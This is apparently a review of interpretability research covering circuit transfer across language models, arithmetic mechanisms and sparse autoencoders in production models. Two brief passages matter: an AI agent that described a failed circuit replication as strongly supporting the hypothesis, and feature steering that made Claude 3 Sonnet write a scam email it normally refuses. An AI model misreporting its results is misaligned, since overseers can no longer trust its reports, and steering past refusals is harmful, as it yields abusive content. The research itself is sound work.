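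Self-repair can't explain the 82 points that Pythia lost without its previous-token heads. General damage to the model can't explain the loss either, because removing the same heads did not reduce performance on the greater-than task. Previous-token heads play only a small part in the published GPT-2 circuit. The study therefore gives good evidence that the importance of each type of head varies between models, but weaker evidence that the overall algorithm varies.

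Xu ran no comparable experiment on GPT-2 small because the model appeared to fail the task, preferring the right name on only 57% of prompts. Wang's group had reported 99.3%, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) also found nearly perfect performance on this measure. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports about 80% accuracy. Something in Xu's set-up evidently didn't suit GPT-2 small, though the three larger models did well on the same prompts.

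Results on the greater-than task also varied between the models. Removing the five heads that attended most selectively to the start year lowered Pythia's score by 69 points, OLMo's by less than one and OLMoE's by about five. In OLMo, the removal narrowed the gap between valid and invalid years but changed few answers. Xu did not test the main part of GPT-2 small's circuit, because that model makes the comparison in its MLP layers and Xu removed only attention heads.

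Even the same heads can carry different information. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt by finding the directions that made each head attend where it did. The circuit depended heavily on the order of the two names in GPT-2 small, and more on small changes of wording in Pythia-160M. When they gave models the name task in four languages, the circuits shared many components, but the information passing between those components was often specific to one language.

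### Components shared between tasks

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo and colleagues found the name circuit in GPT-2 medium, a larger version of GPT-2 small. The model also used most of the circuit's heads to answer questions about the colours of objects. If models use the same parts for many tasks, a detailed study of one task would also explain some of the others.

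However, shared components are informative only if they do something specific. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found 17 components common to the circuits for six tasks in Llama 3.2 3B. Fourteen were whole MLP layers, which are so large that two tasks could use entirely different neurons within them. The other three were attention heads, one of which attended mostly to the start of the text. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks.

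Heads that serve many tasks don't reliably appear in the same layers of different models either. *Beyond Patching* (2026) found them in the first three layers of GPT-2 small, and ablation confirmed that they mattered. In Pythia-160M, which also has 12 layers, the candidates were in layers 9 and 10, and removing them did no more damage than removing random components. The Pythia result is therefore weak evidence that the model has a shared set of heads at all.

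### Remembered facts and copied falsehoods

Ortu and colleagues (2024) studied how a model comes to output either a fact it has learned or a false statement from its prompt. Given the prompt "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", the model can recall "Apple" or copy "Google". They reported similar mechanisms in GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B.

*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* reran the experiments and first found a fault in the data. Ortu's group had said that the models could recall the fact behind every prompt, but without the false statement, GPT-2 small answered only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts correctly, and Pythia answered 9,137. The new study selected suitable prompts for each model and retested the claims.

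Most of the findings held in both models. Attention layers influenced the choice between the fact and the copied answer more than MLP layers did, and a few heads in the later layers had most of the effect. Heads that favoured the fact worked mainly by suppressing the copied answer.

GPT-2 small seemed to store a fact at the position of the subject, such as "iPhone" in "iPhone was developed by", but mainly for prompts about vehicles and electronics, where product names often include the answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". This did not hold in Pythia, where the words of the relation, such as "was developed by", influenced the factual answer more than the subject did.

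The two heads that Ortu's group singled out in GPT-2 small, 10.7 and 11.10, are the negative name movers from the name circuit. Multiplying these heads' attention to the false answer by five raised the share of factual answers from 5% to 46%. This fits the copy-suppression account, in which more attention to the false answer should suppress it more strongly. It is also rare for two research groups studying different tasks to find the same heads with the same function.

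The intervention was less general than the overall figure suggests. The factual answer won most often only for prompts about vehicles, computers and the internet. Rewording the second sentence as a question raised the factual share to 50% without changing the heads.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers found one head that strongly favoured the copied answer, while the preference for the factual answer was spread over many heads. Switching off the copying head, or strengthening the two most important factual heads, raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%. Llama may use more heads for this task, or the researchers may have missed the important ones because they chose heads by converting activations directly into logits, which can be unreliable in larger models.

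### Does attention design matter more than size?

Researchers have generally expected circuits to become harder to isolate as models grow. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), by Lieberum and colleagues, was an early test at large scale. It examined how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, answers multiple-choice questions. The standard techniques still located the relevant components, but the researchers could only partly explain what those components represented. The study was evidence that the methods could work on a large model, but it could not show that a GPT-2 circuit recurs, because GPT-2 small is very poor at multiple-choice questions.

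Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that the type of attention matters more than the number of parameters. In standard attention, which Pythia uses, every head has its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, which Qwen2.5 uses, several query heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. Venkatesh tested three sizes of each family, removing heads in order of importance until performance had fallen by 80%:

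| Model | Logit gap on name task | Removals: name task | Removals: repeated tokens | Removals: facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.29 | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.41 | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.55 | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.39 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.37 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.79 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The last column uses only facts that every model in the family recalled correctly. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the paper's text reports eight removals on this task, not one.

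The design doesn't isolate the effect of attention type because, as Venkatesh acknowledges, Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. The factual task also used different prompts, giving Pythia sentences to complete and Qwen questions to answer. Isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require training matched models with and without it.

The counts also measure different things. One removal in Pythia takes out one query head, but one removal in Qwen takes out a set of keys and values and the six or seven query heads that share it. On the name task, Qwen therefore lost six or seven query heads, while Pythia needed to lose only two to five, so this result doesn't support the claim that Qwen's circuit is more concentrated. The gap on facts is too large to be explained by this difference in counting alone.

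In the two larger Qwen models, the critical heads for both names and facts were in the first layer, where damage can affect every later layer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, removing one group of heads from the first layer disables half of that layer's query heads. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that removing a few heads, typically in the first or second layer, harmed many unrelated tasks in Llama models and two Qwen models. One damaged model answered every programming problem with the same function for testing prime numbers. Xu found that removing any five first-layer heads could be destructive. Because Venkatesh used heads from other layers as controls, the comparison can't show whether the critical first-layer heads do anything specific to names or facts.

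Another weakness of the name results is that Pythia-1.4B's logit for the right name was only 0.41 higher than its logit for the wrong one, about a tenth of the gap that Xu measured in the smaller Pythia 1B. When the gap is that small, even modest damage can count as an 80% loss.

Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B also use grouped-query attention but do not fit the pattern. Llama showed less specialised heads in the study of facts and falsehoods. In Gemma, *Test, then Route* (2026) found that the strongest head carrying the answer on the name task accounted for only 27% of the effect. Those studies used different methods, so they don't refute the hypothesis, but they make it risky to assume that circuits in modern production systems will be easy to isolate just because many of those systems share keys and values.

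### Checking the code behind the claims

All of these comparisons depend on the original experiments being repeatable. *The Story is Not the Science* used an AI agent to run the code behind interpretability research and check the results. More than 90% of the 30 projects failed at least one reproducibility check, but this doesn't mean that most published findings are wrong. AI agents had produced 20 of the projects, and the other ten were code that human researchers had published with their papers. A single block of redundant code could count as a failure, and people agreed with the agent's verdict on redundancy in fewer than half of cases.

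Some problems were more serious. One published project on removing concepts from models lacked the code for two experiments reported in its paper. Another, on how models track people's beliefs, included a file that would not open. When an AI agent tried to replicate the name circuit, the isolated circuit scored −4.2% of the full model's performance, yet the agent wrote that the result strongly supported the hypothesis. The agent was at fault, so its result is not evidence against Wang's circuit.

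The study also checked whether findings held in a new model, but set a low bar. The checking agent could try up to three alternatives, and one successful example was enough to pass. Some checks tested only a broad claim, such as whether early layers had a similar function. Passing is therefore much weaker evidence of transfer than the tests in this table:

| Claim | Original model | Models retested | Outcome |
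|---|---|---|---|
| The name task uses a three-step algorithm | GPT-2 small | Pythia, 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters | Largely held, while individual heads changed during training |
| The name circuit's heads also serve other tasks | GPT-2 small (name circuit) | GPT-2 medium | Most heads also served a task about colours |
| Name movers and S-inhibition heads are central to the name task | GPT-2 small | Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B, OLMoE | The most important type of head differed in each |
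| Copy-suppression heads lower the right name's logit | GPT-2 small | Pythia | The heads recurred but helped the right name |
| Attention heads bring the start year to the end of a greater-than prompt | GPT-2 small | Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B, OLMoE | Large effect on accuracy in Pythia, little in the others |
| A few heads decide between a fact and a copied falsehood | GPT-2 small, Pythia 6.9B | The same two, and Llama 3.1 8B | Held in the first two, much weaker in Llama |
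| Models store the fact at the subject's position | GPT-2 small, Pythia 6.9B | The same two | Failed in Pythia; in GPT-2 small, mostly due to product names that contain the answer |
| Grouped-query attention concentrates circuits | Qwen2.5, compared with Pythia | No matched models | Untested in isolation |

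## How large language models add, compared with the modular-addition networks

Addition is a more direct test of transfer than the name task, because researchers already had a detailed account of how small networks do it. The modular-addition networks represent numbers on circles, which suit sums that wrap around. A language model could use a circle with ten positions to find the last digit of an ordinary sum, because that digit wraps around even though the whole sum doesn't. For example, 7 + 5 and 47 + 85 both end in 2.

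### Waves in pretrained models

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), Zhou, Fu and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, to answer questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260. The model got 99.7% of new sums right. The researchers then calculated how much each layer raised the logit of every possible answer.

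The results formed waves along the number line. For 15 + 93, one MLP layer raised the logits of all even numbers, which is a wave with a period of 2. Other short waves had periods of about 2.5, 5 and 10. Long waves favoured numbers in the general area of 108, and the short ones then separated 108 from its neighbours. Removing waves from different parts of the model reduced its accuracy as follows:

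| Waves removed | From attention layers | From MLP layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Removing the long waves from the model's MLP layers caused errors of 10, 50 or 100, while removing the short waves from its attention layers caused errors smaller than 6. The MLP layers therefore do most of the estimating, and the attention layers do more to get the last digit right.

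The short waves came from pretraining on text. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL only on the sums, starting from random weights, it developed no such waves. It reached 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. GPT-2 small trained the same way reached only 54%, but it reached 100% in all five runs when it started with the number embeddings (input vectors) of a pretrained model. The modular-addition networks, by contrast, developed their waves by learning the task.

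GPT-J and Phi-2, two open models with no extra training on sums, showed similar waves when their prompts included four examples. The researchers suspected that closed models use them too, because the errors of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all multiples of 10. This is weak evidence, since any method that handles the last digit separately can produce such errors, including column addition with a forgotten carry.

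### A helix for numbers

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, went further and argued that large models use the Clock, the algorithm Nanda's group had proposed for small networks. They studied sums of numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In their account, a model represents a number $a$ by its size and its position on four circles:

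$$h(a) = C\left(a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\right)^{\!\top}, \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

The matrix $C$ places these nine values in the residual stream. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, so "Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" calls the whole arrangement a generalised helix.

To test the fitted helix, they patched it into GPT-J in place of the real activation for a number. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 6.13 for the nine directions in which the activations varied most. The helix therefore captures most of what the model needs for addition. It did worse than those nine directions on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and simple equations, so it is probably not the model's whole representation of a number.

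According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, attention heads in GPT-J copy the two helices to the last token, MLP layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. They could not isolate how the MLP layers combine the two helices, which is the step where the Clock and Pizza accounts of small networks differ. A model could produce a helix for the sum by either method, so their evidence supports the helix representation more strongly than the Clock algorithm. The helix for the sum also explained less in Llama than in the other two models.

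### Many narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, plus two Llama 3 models, and reached a different conclusion. They argued that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", much as Lin and colleagues had proposed for Othello-GPT.

The arithmetic circuit in Llama 3 8B had a faithfulness of 96%. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLP layers compute the answer. About 200 neurons per layer were enough for each operation. One of these neurons responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. For "226 − 68", it slightly raises the logit of 158, and many such small increases together make 158 the answer. An automated procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one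 simple rule. The standard was fairly loose, since a match required only 60% overlap between the prompts that activated the neuron and those the rule covers.

The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to every even sum follows both a simple rule and a wave with a period of 2. The accounts differ mainly on whether such neurons form an organised system or a loose collection.

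A production system is similarly difficult to interpret. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic had deployed. A blog review of the paper describes Haiku's method of addition as a set of learned heuristics and "lookup table" features. One feature becomes active when the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and promotes answers that end in 5. This is one entry in a table for addition modulo 10, so Haiku treats the last digit separately. But a model could store such a table without putting numbers on a circle, so the feature is not evidence that Haiku adds angles.

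### Circles for weekdays and months

Calendar questions should suit the modular algorithm better, because weeks and years wrap around. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for features that need more than one dimension. They grouped dictionary entries with similar directions and checked whether each group's activations could be split into simpler features. In both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, days of the week and months formed circles in calendar order.

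They then gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and counted the right answers:

| Model | Weekdays, out of 49 | Months, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has the circles but does no better than guessing, so a model can have a circular representation without being able to calculate with it. In Mistral and Llama, the researchers moved the activation for the starting day or month to another point on the fitted circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as patching the whole activation. These models evidently read the starting day or month from the circle, but the experiment doesn't show that they find the answer by moving around it.

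Engels and colleagues also found that "very early on Monday" shifted the representation slightly towards Sunday, which suggested that the circle might represent time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times moved the representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "notably dusty" had similar effects. When the researchers pushed the activation halfway to the next day, the model's predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. They concluded that the weekdays are seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. Weekdays are an easy case for that conclusion because there are only seven of them, and the study did not cover continuous properties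 such as colour.

### Six months after August

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked what Llama 3.1 8B does with these circles. The model could answer "What month is six months after August?" in at least two ways. It could move six places around the circle of months and arrive at February in one step, as a modular-addition network would. Or it could treat August as 8, calculate 6 + 8 = 14, then work out that 14 means February.

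The model's mistakes were already evidence for the two-step method. It was always right when the sum was 12 or less, as in "three months after June", but its accuracy fell to 55% when the sum was more than 12. If the model were adding on a circle, going past December should not have made the problem harder.

To find where the calculation happens, Feucht and colleagues searched the residual stream for small sets of directions that each encode just one piece of information. If a set encodes the starting month, patching it from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December. At the last token, just before the MLP in layer 18, they could change the starting month or the number of months separately. Just after that MLP, they could no longer change either one cleanly, but they could change the answer. The pattern was nearly the same for months, weekdays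 and hours. The circle for the answer did not appear reliably at the last token until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the model had combined its inputs.

They then patched between calendar questions and ordinary sums:

- **From sums to months.** Patching from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months should make the model answer "February". At layer 18, such patches worked about as often as the model answers month questions correctly by itself.
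- **From months to sums.** Patching from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum should make the model answer 14. Patches of this kind gave the predicted number more than 60% of the time, if one counts a curious tendency to answer 114 instead. They never made the model name a month.

The patches into ordinary sums are the strongest evidence against the one-step method. Totals of 3 and 15 both mean March, so a model that had moved around a circle of twelve would no longer distinguish them, but Llama still did. The patch also revealed the right total for 63% of the questions that Llama got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", so many of its errors arise when it converts the total into a month.

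### Twenty-eight shared neurons

The model's representation of the total contains the same decimal waves that earlier studies found. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on ordinary sums to read waves with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, then used the directions the probes found to steer the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. The steering worked on average, but only when they made the waves ten times stronger than normal, and it failed on some prompts. Later layers probably use other information besides the waves found in layer 18.

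Most of the calculation in that layer's MLP comes from 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total. The researchers selected them by how strongly their output weights point in the directions that carry the total. Of the neurons that met the same standard for the calendar and clock tasks, all but one were among these 28. The table gives the model's accuracy when they switched off either the 28 neurons or all the others in that MLP:

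| Task | Unaltered | Only the 28 left on | The 28 switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, adding 1–7 | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% |
| Months, adding 1–12 | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% |
| Hours, adding 1–24 | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% |
| Ordinary sums | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% |

Without the 28 neurons, the model still did much better than chance, so other parts of it must help.

The neurons fall into groups, one for each period. When the model works out what time it will be four hours after 18:00, the period-5 group produces an arrow that points to 2 on a circle of five, because 22 divided by 5 leaves a remainder of 2. Other groups do the same on their own circles, and together they identify 22. Two neurons handle whether the total is odd or even, and switching off only these shifts probability to the neighbouring answers. This supports the view that the neurons form an organised system, even though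 each one also seems to follow a simple rule.

Like the small networks, Llama represents numbers with waves and uses groups of neurons to work out the sum modulo small numbers, but it does not use their one-step modular algorithm. A network trained to add modulo 12 would learn waves that fit a cycle of twelve, so its answer would need no conversion. Llama uses decimal waves whether the cycle has 7, 12 or 24 steps, then converts the result to fit the cycle.

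The explanation fits weekdays least well. The patches worked only when the researchers assumed that Llama represents Monday as 5, but steering worked best with Saturday as 0. They say they don't understand how the model numbers the days, and they didn't study how it converts a sum of 14 into February or how it handles questions that count backwards. They caution that the mechanism may not exist outside Llama 3.1 8B, although other models have similar waves and circles.

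### Similar waves, different structure

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every language model they examined, including some that are not transformers. The waves also appeared in older word embeddings and in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text. Finding them is therefore not enough to show that a model has learned anything useful about numbers.

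A more demanding test is whether a linear probe can read a number's remainder from its embedding. The researchers trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on the same text and scored the probes from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect):

| Source of the waves | Remainder after division by 2 | Remainder after division by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent network | 95 | 78 |
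| LSTM, an older recurrent network | about 0 | about 0 |
| Frequency of each number in the text | about 0 | about 0 |

The LSTM had a stronger wave of period 10 than the transformer, yet the probe could not read the last digit from it. A simplified version of the researchers' proof shows how this can happen. Write each number as $n = r + 10m$, where $r$ is the last digit, and represent it by the single value

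$$e(n) = r + Bm.$$

The wave of period 10 is equally strong whatever $B$ is, because its strength depends only on how the average value changes with the last digit. If $B$ is tiny, all numbers that end in 3 have values close to 3, so the last digit is easy to read from the value. But if $B$ is 1, then 3, 12 and 21 all have the value 3, so the last digit can't be recovered from it.

What the network learns from the text also matters. When the researchers replaced every number in the training text with a random one, keeping the number frequencies the same, the transformer still developed the waves, but the probe's accuracy fell to chance. Fu and colleagues warn that earlier studies, including those by Nanda's and Zhou's groups, relied too much on the waves. The warning is fair, but both groups had also removed waves and measured how much performance dropped, and number frequencies alone would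 not explain that drop.

The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, can determine whether networks trained only on addition develop these waves. This study's tokenizer puts up to three digits in a token, so a nine-digit number takes three tokens. To produce each token of the answer, the network has to add modulo 1,000, with a possible carry. Networks trained on such sums developed waves of period 2, 5 and 10 and scored nearly perfectly on the probes, under both training methods tested. When every number and answer fitted into one token, the networks didn't need modular addition. Their waves varied with the training method and the random seed, and the probes stayed near chance. This could also explain why Zhou's models developed no short waves when they learned only from sums, since those numbers were single tokens too.

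The periods depend on the base in which numbers are written. Networks that learned to add in base 15 represented remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 instead. In base 16, the waves had no consistent periods and the probes did no better than chance. The researchers argue that a network can split the task into smaller independent ones in base 10 or 15, because each is a product of two different primes, but not in base 16, because 16 is a power of 2.

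## Sparse autoencoders: from toy models to production systems

Engels and colleagues found the circles for weekdays and months with sparse autoencoders, and Lindsey and colleagues found Claude 3.5 Haiku's "lookup table" features with a related method. Both methods are based on the idea, from the toy models of superposition, that a layer represents many features in overlapping directions but only a few are active at once. If real networks work this way, researchers should be able to recover the directions from the activations alone, without deciding in advance what to look for.

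### Recovering overlapping features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of directions and describes each activation vector $x$ as a combination of a few of them:

1. An encoder calculates how active each dictionary entry is: $f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x + b_i)$.
2. A decoder adds up the entries' directions $d_i$ in those amounts: $\hat x = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$.

Training adjusts the weights, the directions and the constants $b_i$ and $c$ to minimise the average of

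$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert.$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises activity, so most entries stay at zero for any given token. Each activity is multiplied by the length of $d_i$ so that training can't reduce the penalty just by making activities tiny and directions long.

The dictionary has more entries than $x$ has dimensions, so many combinations of entries can rebuild the same vector, and the penalty favours the one with the smallest total strength. In the pentagon from the toy models, for example, five features share two dimensions. If one feature is active with strength 1, the autoencoder could rebuild the vector exactly from that feature's direction alone, with a penalty of $\lambda$. It could also rebuild it exactly from the two neighbouring directions, 72 degrees away on either side, with a strength of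 1.62 each, but the penalty would then be $3.24\lambda$.

The penalty also causes shrinkage, which means the autoencoder systematically underestimates how strong features are. If one feature of length 1 has a true strength of $s$ and the autoencoder estimates it as $f$, the loss $(s-f)^2 + \lambda f$ is lowest at $f = s - \lambda/2$.

Anthropic's researchers first tried to avoid the problem by training networks without superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explains why with an example of a single on/off neuron and four equally common features, A to D. Exactly one feature is present at a time, and each calls for a different next token. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but otherwise has to guess among three tokens, for an average loss of $\tfrac34\ln 3 \approx 0.82$.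 If it responds to both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is only $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training on next-token prediction therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. The researchers instead left the network as it was and separated the features afterwards.

### 4,096 features from 512 neurons

Bricken and colleagues worked with a one-layer transformer whose MLP layer has 512 neurons. It was roughly the simplest language model that Elhage's attention-only methods could not handle. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on 8 billion activation vectors, and studied one with 4,096 entries most closely.

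One feature in the dictionary responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature. That share rises from 25% at the lowest activations to 98% at high ones. Nobody would have found this feature by examining neurons, because only one neuron had any Arabic among its 20 strongest examples, and only one of those 20 was Arabic. The researchers also trained a second transformer from another random seed, gave it its own dictionary, and found a feature whose activity correlated with the first at 0.91. Features for Hebrew and for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, recurred about as well. The researchers had chosen these examples because they are easy to check, so they don't represent the whole dictionary.

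To judge how interpretable typical features were, one of the researchers scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The samples came from the whole range of activations, not just the strongest, which can be misleading on their own. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and the researcher considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. A score of 0 meant the researcher could not even guess what a neuron represented.

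The dictionary was also fairly complete by one measure. Replacing the layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions harmed the model's predictions 21% as much as removing the layer did, so the dictionary recovered 79% of the layer's contribution. The largest dictionary recovered 94.5%. However, the remainder may contain a great many rare features.

Larger dictionaries divided features more finely. One base64 feature in the smallest dictionary became three in the 4,096-entry version and more in the next size up. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would eventually settle on an ideal set of "true features".

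### From GPT-2 small to Claude 3 Sonnet

Huben, Cunningham and colleagues developed the same approach in parallel, also in response to superposition, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024). Joseph Bloom released SAEs for every layer of GPT-2 small's residual stream that year, but it remained unclear whether the method would work on a model people actually used.

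In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. They trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through the model:

| Dictionary entries | Never active in a sample of 10 million tokens | Entries left |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
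| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 11.7 million |

On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. Some features were surprisingly abstract. One responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and to pictures of it, although the researchers had trained the dictionary only on text. Another responds to a misspelled variable name in three programming languages and to errors such as division by zero, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence.

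The researchers then fixed individual features at artificial values while the model wrote its answer, a technique called steering. The values are multiples of the highest activation they had observed:

| Feature | Fixed at | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10× | Described itself as the bridge |
| Errors in code | 3× | Invented an error message for correct code |
| Errors in code | −5× | Gave the output that faulty code would have produced without the fault |
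| Functions that add | 5× | Answered 3 for a function that multiplies 1 by 2 |
| Scam emails | 10× | Wrote a scam email that it normally refuses to write |
| Internal conflict | 2× | Admitted that it could not "forget" a word, after normally claiming that it had |

These effects are strong evidence that the labels describe something the model can use, because the researchers chose each label from the texts that activate the feature, before seeing what steering would do. The effects are weaker evidence about the model's ordinary behaviour, since a feature that takes over the output at ten times its usual maximum may have a minor role at normal strength. The researchers also found that the addition feature was among the ten most influential when the model ran code that adds, which is closer to the evidence one would want for every feature.

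Templeton and colleagues were cautious about interpreting features for deception, power-seeking and biological weapons. A model trained on many stories about betrayal should represent betrayal, and having the feature doesn't make the model treacherous. They also thought their dictionaries were probably missing most of the model's features, and that the full set might be orders of magnitude larger. Finding them all with the same method would take much more computing power than training Claude took.

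### Tracing steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A dictionary lists the features at one point in a model but does not show how the model computes one from another. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) addressed this by replacing the model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. The transcoder is trained to reproduce the MLP outputs with few active features.

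For an 18-layer test model, a replacement using a transcoder with 10 million features predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add back the difference between the replacement's outputs and the real ones, and keep the original's attention patterns. The corrected version gives exactly the original's output, but this doesn't prove that the two use the same mechanism, because the correction guarantees the match.

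With the attention patterns fixed, the influence of one feature on another becomes a simple sum. The input to feature $t$, before its activation function, is

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of each earlier feature, input token or correction, and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of its connection to $t$. The researchers draw these contributions as an attribution graph and remove the weakest. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains.

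Lindsey and colleagues used a transcoder with 30 million features to study Haiku, which completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In their graph of feature interactions, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". A more direct route from Dallas to Austin also contributed. To test the two-step route in Haiku itself, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features they had found with a prompt about Oakland. The answer changed to "Sacramento".

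They also examined how Haiku writes rhymes. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began, although the researchers had expected Haiku to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word. Suppressing these features and activating one for "green" made a different ending more likely, but only when the researchers did it at the line break. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so this kind of planning was either not universal or not always visible.

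These were the successes. The researchers estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs capture a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Some of the gaps come from the design:

- **Attention.** The graphs show what information an attention head moves but not why the head attended there. For an induction head, a graph would show the copied token but miss the match that led the head to it.
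- **Corrections.** Nobody can interpret the differences that the researchers add back, and a graph can't trace where they come from.
- **Mechanisms.** The replacement may reach the same answer by another route, so each graph is a hypothesis. Interventions on the real model provide the main check.

The acronym for a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" illustrates the first gap. The test model correctly continued "(N" with "DAG", and the graph traced each of those three letters to its word, but "National" hardly seemed to matter. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affected where the attention heads attended, an effect their method leaves out.

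### Interpretable features in random networks

Bricken and colleagues tested whether a dictionary's features come from the model or from its input text. They shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix of their one-layer transformer, which destroyed whatever it had learned, and trained a new dictionary. Many of the resulting features responded to a single token, such as "file", and the researchers could make little sense of the rest. They concluded that training had created much richer structure than the text alone provides.

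In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues repeated the comparison in Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They randomised the weights in several ways, trained SAEs on each version, and scored the features with the usual automated method. In this method, a language model writes an explanation of a feature from examples of text that activate it, and a language model then uses the explanation to judge which highlighted tokens really activate the feature.

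In many settings, the trained and randomised models scored about the same. Scores fell close to chance in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so the similarity was not due to a scoring method that rates everything highly. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower, which agrees with Bricken's result, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

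Part of the explanation may be that random layers preserve the sparse structure of language. Suppose the input is $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists a few active features and the columns of $D$ are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

The directions have changed, but the same few features are active, so an SAE can still find them. Small simulations suggested that something similar can happen with nonlinear layers, which may even make the structure sparser.

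Heap and colleagues found that trained and randomised models did differ in how widely a feature's activity spreads over different tokens, and they do not conclude that SAEs fail on trained models. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if the features become more abstract. In randomised models, features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. A feature that responds only to the word "file" is easy to explain and scores well, but it shows very little about what the model learned. The study seriously weakens the average score as evidence. It does much less to weaken the evidence from features like the bridge or the code error, which respond to many different tokens and change the output in the expected way.

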